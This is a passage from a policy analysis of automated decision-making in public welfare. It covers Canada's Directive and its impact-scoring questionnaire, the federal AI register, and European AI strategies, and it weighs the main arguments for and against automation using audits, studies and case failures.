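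The Directive also covers rule-based software, most of which the EU AI Act leaves out. It applies when software assists or replaces human judgement. Software that only does calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as checking that an applicant is at least 18, is exempt.

Canada's rule would probably have covered Australia's Robodebt. Income averaging was a calculation, but Australian law did not prescribe it, and it replaced an officer's judgement about whether a debt existed. However, under the Canadian system a department makes the initial decision about whether the rule covers its own software, and the department that ran Robodebt might have called it a mere calculation.

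The Directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department changes them significantly. The Treasury Board amended the Directive in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring other existing systems into line, The Button Newsletter reports.

### What departments must do at each level

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Level I means little or no impact on people and Level IV means very high impact. These are the main duties in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

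| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
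| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The explanation a department must give also depends on the system's level. For a Level I system, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. If it uses a Level III or IV system to help decide a claim and refuses the benefit, it must explain that particular decision to the applicant.

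At every level, departments must also set up tests for bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, consult their lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. They only have to tell people about appeal routes that already exist. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that these routes be timely, effective and easy to use, and that departments record complaints and every case in which staff override the system. Recording overrides would be valuable because an override rate near zero can be a sign that staff are approving the system's decisions without checking them.

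The peer review has limited independence because a department can choose the reviewers, including a contractor with relevant expertise. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board decides on the consequences, and the Directive gives claimants no separate way to complain.

### How the questionnaire sets the level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer carries points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum for each area. The last column below shows scores for a hypothetical tool that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or refusal.

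| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The safeguard questions produce a mitigation score of up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails and privacy protection. If R is the raw impact score and M the mitigation score, the current score C is

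C = R, if M is below 80% of 77

C = 0.85 × R, if M is at least 80% of 77

The level depends on C as a percentage of 169. Level I covers up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% or more.

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs 62 points to earn the deduction. For the invented tool, the 62nd point changes the outcome:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
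|---|---|---|
| Current score | 95 | 80.75 |
| Share of maximum | 56% | 48% |
| Level | III | II |
| Who makes the final decision | A human | Software may |

The 15% deduction is modest and gives departments a reason to add safeguards early. But here it removes the requirement for a human decision, and that requirement may protect a disabled applicant better than the measure that earned the last point. Any tool with a raw score between about 86 and 99 could drop from Level III to Level II in the same way.

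### What a self-completed score can miss

Department staff answer the questions themselves. If they don't know an answer, they are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option. On a risk question, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer. If the team behind the invented tool had left out 11 points of risk because it had not investigated them, the raw score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the tool would be at Level II without any deduction.

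Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a very high score in another. Data questions carry slightly more weight than impact questions. A system with all 52 impact points and none in any other area would score 31%. That would put it at Level II, where it could refuse benefits without a human decision. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but simple software with severe effects, like Robodebt's, could easily score lower than a complicated model that does little harm.

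The safeguard questions mostly concern whether the department has certain processes, such as data quality checks or a route for appeals. A department can have all of these and still run a model with a high false positive rate.

Departments must complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, publish the result, and be ready to provide evidence for their answers. Expert peer reviewers may also spot mistakes, but Level I systems need no peer review. A department that wrongly places a system at Level I therefore avoids the review most likely to reveal the error. Agencies also complete the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment themselves, but it does not produce a score that reduces their duties.

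### The Employment Insurance model

ESDC published an assessment of its Employment Insurance model, which sets aside recalculations that would probably change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a raw score of 30, with no deduction for its mitigation score of 29, and places it at Level I. ESDC used an earlier set of questions, but 30 points would be 18% on the current scale, which is also Level I.

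Level I is defensible because the model does not refuse anyone's claim. Its mistakes could still cost someone money if it sets aside a case in which a recalculation would have raised the benefit. ESDC's safeguard is that officers will recalculate if the claimant asks about the file. But the rule requires no notice for a Level I system, so a claimant may have no reason to ask. ESDC could check for missed increases by recalculating a random sample of the cases that the model set aside.

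No official audit of whether departments follow the Directive appears to have been published. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest substitute, a count from a register run by researchers at Western University. Only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had publicly available government assessments. The other 96% did not necessarily break the rules, since many are outside the Directive's scope, for example because they are too old or support no decisions about people. But with so few assessments published, the public can seldom see how a department scored a tool.

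### The AI register

The federal government launched its first AI register in November 2025, listing over 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Officials called it a "minimum viable product" and assembled it from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliament and replies to access-to-information requests.

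Das and colleagues studied all 409 entries. They counted the systems by user, status, developer and use of personal data. One researcher then coded the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the software, the bureaucracy around it and staff discretion. The other authors discussed and revised the codes.

| What the register shows | Share of the 409 systems |
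|---|---|
| Intended for government employees | 86% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Developed in-house | 43% |
| Developed by outside vendors | 38% |
| Uses personal information | 21% |
| Does not specify its use of data | 24% |

A tool for employees can affect claimants a great deal, so the figure of 86% is less reassuring than it may sound. The Employment Insurance model is one example, and most of the fraud models in other countries also send their results to staff.

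The entries explain what a tool does much better than how people use it, and they rarely mention how staff learn to interpret the output or what happens when it is wrong. Some entries describe a system as a pilot, but many do not mention uncertainty. One ESDC tool checks identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. Its entry refers to cases in which "certain criteria are met" but does not explain how poor images or new kinds of forgery might cause errors. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools rather than as decisions that people might contest.

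They also found that the register lists only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and that it does not list Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa applications, under that name. Some of the unlisted departments and agencies may not use AI. As with the Dutch register, nobody outside government can tell how complete the list is.

Das and colleagues analysed the register but did not test the systems or observe staff, so an entry that omits training is not evidence that nobody received any. They also did not measure how consistently different researchers would code the same entry. Some information may be missing from the register because officials compiled this first version from documents written for other purposes.

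The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, which will be a fairer basis for judging it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation from January to March 2026, and officials were drafting the new version in June. The government has also committed to a register with information on how models were trained, how departments measure success, and how they find and reduce bias. For claimants, the most useful additions would be each system's error rates and a link to its impact assessment.

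### Provincial welfare is outside the Directive

The Directive does not bind provinces or municipalities, and the federal register does not cover their systems. Provinces run most social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people with little or no income.

Suppose a single mother receives Employment Insurance, then social assistance when it runs out, and the Canada Child Benefit throughout. The Directive protects her only in decisions about Employment Insurance, and only if ESDC's software is new enough. If a province used a risk score to decide whether to investigate her social assistance claim, that province's rules would determine whether she had a right to notice, an explanation or a human decision.

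## The wider argument over automating welfare

Six countries are too few to show what governments generally plan to do with AI in public administration. For a wider view, van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi (2023), in *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government*, compared 26 national AI strategies from 25 European countries. They found 816 passages that explicitly proposed a step to help public administrations develop or use AI, ranging from 14 in the Lithuanian strategy to 77 in the French one. They grouped these passages into types they developed while reading. Some passages fit more than one type, so the 816 passages received 1,050 codes.

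| Type of measure | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and data management | 177 | 16.9% |
| Ethical principles and guidance | 126 | 12.0% |
| Partnerships with companies | 121 | 11.5% |
| Staff skills | 98 | 9.3% |
| Awareness of AI | 87 | 8.3% |
| Legislation | 87 | 8.3% |
| New teams or institutions | 80 | 7.6% |
| Research | 67 | 6.4% |
| Testing | 66 | 6.3% |
| Funding | 49 | 4.7% |
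| Other | 92 | 8.8% |

The strategies mention funding fewer than two times each on average, and these mentions are not necessarily promises of money. Of the five examples that van Noordt and colleagues give, only the British one includes a sum, £20 million for a fund for companies that sell technology to government. A Polish example is a recommendation that public bodies should in principle spend at least 10% of their procurement budgets on AI. A Latvian one is only a suggestion that copying an Estonian funding scheme would be valuable.

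Counting mentions also gives a large programme the same weight as a staff seminar. The strategies date from February 2022 or earlier, so the comparison includes Denmark's 2019 strategy but not its 2024 approach. Budgets may appear in other documents, such as digital government strategies, which the researchers did not code. None of the researchers' types is specific to welfare.

Later work by Pelissari and colleagues looks at how governments track their AI plans in 13 countries, one of which, South Africa, had no formal strategy. Argentina's strategy defined more than 70 indicators. The researchers started from a Brazilian list of 56 indicators under seven headings, such as training, employment and the adoption of AI, none of which covers wrong decisions or complaints. The OECD's *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union* reports that most EU governments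 coordinate AI policy through committees or working groups, with mixed success.

These comparisons cover plans and how governments manage them. They cannot show whether a tool helped a benefit office or its claimants, which is what supporters and critics of automation disagree about.

### Reformers and critics

The OECD is among the main advocates of reform. Its *Build strategic leadership in high-impact sectors* treats the public sector as one of five areas in which EU governments are trying to lead in AI. The OECD's separate work on social security agencies covers the Finnish and German tools that save staff time on documents and job adverts.

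*Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019) is the best-known critique of welfare automation. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned that governments risked "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". He observed that digitisation had often come with budget cuts, narrower eligibility and harsher sanctions. He drew on visits to the United States and the United Kingdom, existing research, and about 60 submissions from governments, campaigners, academics and others. These sources are good evidence that the harms occur, but not of how common they are.

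Alston expected readers to call the report one-sided and replied that the technology's benefits already had many "cheerleaders". He also thought that AI could greatly improve the lives of poor people if governments stopped concentrating on fraud and savings. His disagreement with the reformers is therefore more about how governments will use the technology than about what it can do.

### Labour, consistency and speed

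Benefit and tax agencies handle far more cases than their staff could examine individually. In the Netherlands, computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). If an official spent ten minutes on each of those 9.9 million returns, the work would take 1.65 million hours a year, or about 990 full-time posts. Hiring that many people for this would be hard to justify given the shortage of workers.

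The best reply is that agencies have already made much of this saving with rule-based automation. Any further saving from AI must come mainly from the cases that simple rules can't settle, or from the reading and writing those cases involve. The Finnish and German tools are evidence for automating paperwork, but much weaker evidence for automating the difficult decisions, where a mistake harms a claimant more.

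Consistency is a better argument for automation than critics sometimes allow, because officials with wide discretion can be very unfair. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how Dutch officials awarded student grants before the process was automated. Officials decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Other officials phoned students to ask how they were getting on, which software would not have done. But a student's grant should not depend on which official handles the file.

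Software applies a rule to everyone, even when the rule is bad. If a programmer had written the sewing rule into the grant system, every female student would have lost money. But an outsider who could read the rules would have found the problem quickly, whereas the prejudices of individual officials are hard to detect. The consistency argument is therefore strongest when the agency publishes its rules.

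Computers can also pay straightforward claims quickly, but people who have unusual claims or cannot apply online may be worse off. Alston cites a 2019 survey in which 22% of the UK population lacked the digital skills needed for daily life, and he wants agencies to keep a genuine non-digital option. Keeping one reduces the savings from automation, but it need not slow down online applications.

### Benefits without an application

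Automation can also help people who are entitled to a benefit but don't claim it. Dutch child benefit is almost automatic. When a municipality registers a birth, the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit, receives the data. Its computers prepare an application, and the parents only have to check it. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of these cases and officials decided the rest. The payment changes automatically when the child turns 6 or 12. Zouridis and colleagues report that the bank also notifies the agency that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers begin preparing an application for it.

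Using automation to find people with unclaimed benefits appeals to both supporters and critics of automated welfare. Catalonia's system for protecting vulnerable households' energy supply has a similar aim, and Hans de Zwart, who opposed Amsterdam's Smart Check, wanted software for finding these people.

There are two good objections to awarding benefits automatically. First, public registers hold the few facts needed to award child benefit, but no register reliably records those needed for a disability benefit, and an agency that awards money on incomplete data may later demand it back. Second, automatic awards require authorities to link their registers, which Amnesty calls mass surveillance when Udbetaling Danmark does it to look for fraud. Alston doubts that promises to keep the data separate will last, because a new government could drop them. A law restricting use of the linked data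 to awarding benefits would help, though a later parliament could change it.

Savings targets also discourage automatic awards. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to €1,000 a year and 80,000 of them claim it. If an automatic award saves half an hour of staff time on each existing claim, it frees 40,000 hours, or 24 full-time posts, worth about €1.4 million at €60,000 per post. But the government would also pay an extra €20 million a year to the 20,000 people who had missed out. The finance ministry will see a project that costs 14 times what it saves, even though Parliament has already decided that these people should have the money.

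### Suspicion of poor people

Alston argues that governments subject benefit recipients to checks that better-off people would never accept. He thinks governments often exaggerate fraud and notes that many apparent frauds result from confusion over complicated rules. An agency that searches enough linked records will find inconsistencies, many of them innocent, and can hold them against claimants.

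Governments can reply that overpayments can cost billions a year and that they screen taxpayers too. In the Netherlands, fraud-risk rules select the 10% of tax returns that officials handle by hand, about 1.1 million a year. This weakens the claim that only poor people are screened automatically. But a suspended benefit can leave a family without money for food, which a late tax assessment seldom does. The objection is therefore strongest against agencies that stop payments while they investigate.

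### Discrimination that totals can hide

Amnesty's concern about the Danish fraud models and the bias that testers found in Smart Check both involve proxies, which are facts that correlate with a trait such as ethnic origin. An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shows how hard it can be to trace a gap between groups to its cause. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of a jobseeker with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's wishes into search terms, the commercial platform TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst then picks a shortlist.

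Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger gaps appear when the audit separates vacancies by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women's shortlisting rate | Men's shortlisting rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
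| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. By that measure, women did worse for mid-salary and full-time jobs, although the overall hiring figures looked fair. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Either they were not using the service, the searches excluded them, or someone had removed them from the dataset.

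The audit can't establish what caused the gaps, which could come from the mix of candidates, the platform, the analysts or all three. It has no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records don't list gender. The platform lets the agency's analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record their search terms. Galdón-Clavell also works for Eticas, which audits AI systems and could gain business from the audit's recommendation of continuous evaluation.

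Critics can point out that a fair total in these results hid unequal treatment, while defenders can reply that digital records made the gaps measurable. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Some narrowing was to be expected because overall rates fell from about 18% to 9%. But assuming equal numbers of men and women, the relative gap shrank too, with women's rate rising from about 69% of men's to 87%.

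Barcelona Activa finds candidates for jobs and does not decide benefits, but its process resembles many benefit systems. In both, software narrows the field and an official makes the choice. An agency that tests only the software or only the final result could miss a gap that arises between them.

### Errors at scale

An official who misunderstands a rule harms the people whose files they handle, but a software fault can affect everyone. Alston cites a new social assistance system in Ontario, Canada. In 2015 the province's auditor general reported 1,132 cases of eligibility and payment errors, involving about C$140 million. That averages C$124,000 per case, so a single fault presumably affected many payments. The system had cost C$290 million by the end of that year and created a lot of extra work for staff, which also weakens the argument that automation saves labour.

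Sweden's public employment service had to withdraw a system in 2018 because as many as 15% of the system's decisions were probably wrong. According to an article that Alston cites, up to 70,000 unemployed people lost payments.

Supporters of automation reply that an agency can correct a fault in an automated system for everyone at once, but may never find the scattered errors of hundreds of officials. This is true only if someone looks for the fault and has the power to stop the system. Robodebt, for example, ran for four years despite repeated warnings.

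Linked systems make errors harder to correct. The Dutch tax authority records people's incomes in a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits. If an income figure is wrong, several agencies may refuse a person's claims while correctly following their own rules, and the claimant has to work out which authority made the original mistake.

### Who has discretion?

Bovens and Zouridis describe bureaucracy changing in three stages. In a "street-level bureaucracy", officials meet claimants and judge their cases. In a "screen-level bureaucracy", they enter facts into forms and decision trees that limit their choices. In a "system-level bureaucracy", software makes most decisions, and the people who design it make the important choices. A designer may have to decide what counts as income or how to treat a missing document. That choice can affect more people than any caseworker's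 judgement, yet the designer never meets a claimant and voters have little chance to influence it.

Appeals are a weak remedy because they usually concern one decision, not the design of the system that made it. Zouridis and colleagues add that governments sometimes rewrite the law to suit the software. As the law becomes more detailed, judges have less room to make exceptions.

A later study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), discussed by Zouridis and colleagues, found that officials in such organisations still had room for interpretation, though the technology concealed it. Officials could influence a result through what they entered. Such discretion can protect claimants, but when hidden it is hard to supervise and may bring back the unfairness that automation was supposed to remove.

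A common proposal for preserving discretion is to let software handle simple cases and leave hard ones to people, which depends on knowing which cases are hard. The Dutch child benefit system refers a case to an official if it carries a fraud-risk tag, or if it has an international element and lacks data. A harsh result does not trigger a referral. Alston gives the example of a claimant who is late for an appointment because of an urgent caring responsibility. Her file may be complete, so a similar system could penalise her without anyone considering why she was late.

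Current language models could read a claimant's letter explaining her case, which older decision trees could not. This weakens the argument that automation must be rigid, but it gives more influence to whoever chooses and instructs the model. A model's reading of the letter is also harder for her to challenge than a written rule. She still needs an easy way to reach an official who can make an exception.

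### Dependence on suppliers

In Barcelona, neither the agency nor the auditor could find out how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. In 2012, South Africa's social security agency hired a company, Cash Paymaster Services, to distribute grants to about a third of the population. After controversy over fees, deductions from the grants and the use of recipients' data, the agency switched to the Post Office in 2018. The change was complicated and raised doubts about whether people could still get their money.

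Few municipalities could afford to build all their software themselves, and building tools in-house removes only part of a government's dependence on outside suppliers. According to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an essay by the campaign group Privacy International, the British government built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, but it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A government that owns the surrounding software and its own test cases can at least compare models and replace the one it uses.

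Agencies also need staff who can judge what they are buying. About a quarter of the measures in the British document that van Noordt and colleagues studied dealt with working with companies, and only one dealt with improving officials' skills. Before signing a contract, agencies with more expertise could demand error rates, logs and a way to export their data. Suppliers could provide all three without revealing their source code.

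### Trust and loss of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the UK react when they learn that government uses AI. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel to resemble the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions, about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each description randomly showed officials doing the work, AI doing it with clear advantages, or AI doing it with the same advantages and one of three warnings. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions.

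| Description | Trust in government | Loss of control (scale of 1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but government comes to depend on it | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but its workings are opaque | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Even the favourable description increased people's sense of losing control, although it also increased trust. Adding any of the warnings reduced trust below trust in officials, and 66–71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

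The experiment described the faults of AI but not those of officials, such as caseworkers treating similar people differently. A warning about officials might have reduced trust too, so the results don't show that people would prefer officials after hearing about the weaknesses of both. The experiment also measured attitudes to government immediately after participants read a text, not the experience of people living on benefits.

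An agency can partly fix the problems raised in the warnings, for example by keeping staff who can do the work without the system or by making decisions easier to appeal. The experiment therefore supports both reformers who want safeguards and critics who want less automation. It did not test whether describing such safeguards would restore trust.

### Do human reviewers correct bad recommendations?

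Most governments rely on human review as their main safeguard. But Wuttke and colleagues, citing work by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, note that a lack of resources or automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer, can make human oversight ineffective even when the rules require it.

Reviewers do sometimes resist a system's results. In Ontario, caseworkers could see that the new system's results were wrong but could not correct them openly, so they reportedly resorted to subterfuge to have claimants treated fairly. In Barcelona, analysts reviewed every list of candidates but recorded no reasons for their choices, so the audit could not establish whether they had reduced the platform's bias or added to it, and in Amsterdam the caseworkers were also biased.

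Counting how often reviewers overrule a system does not show whether their review helps claimants. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers reverse half of the wrong ones, but also 6% of the 900 correct ones. They fix 50 errors and introduce 54, leaving claimants slightly worse off overall, even though overruling the tool in about 10% of cases looks like healthy independence.

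An agency can test whether caseworkers catch wrong recommendations by mixing in files for which experts have already agreed on the right answer, and deliberately attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them. It should run the test under caseworkers' normal workload, since a reviewer with 30 minutes per file may catch mistakes that one with three minutes will miss.
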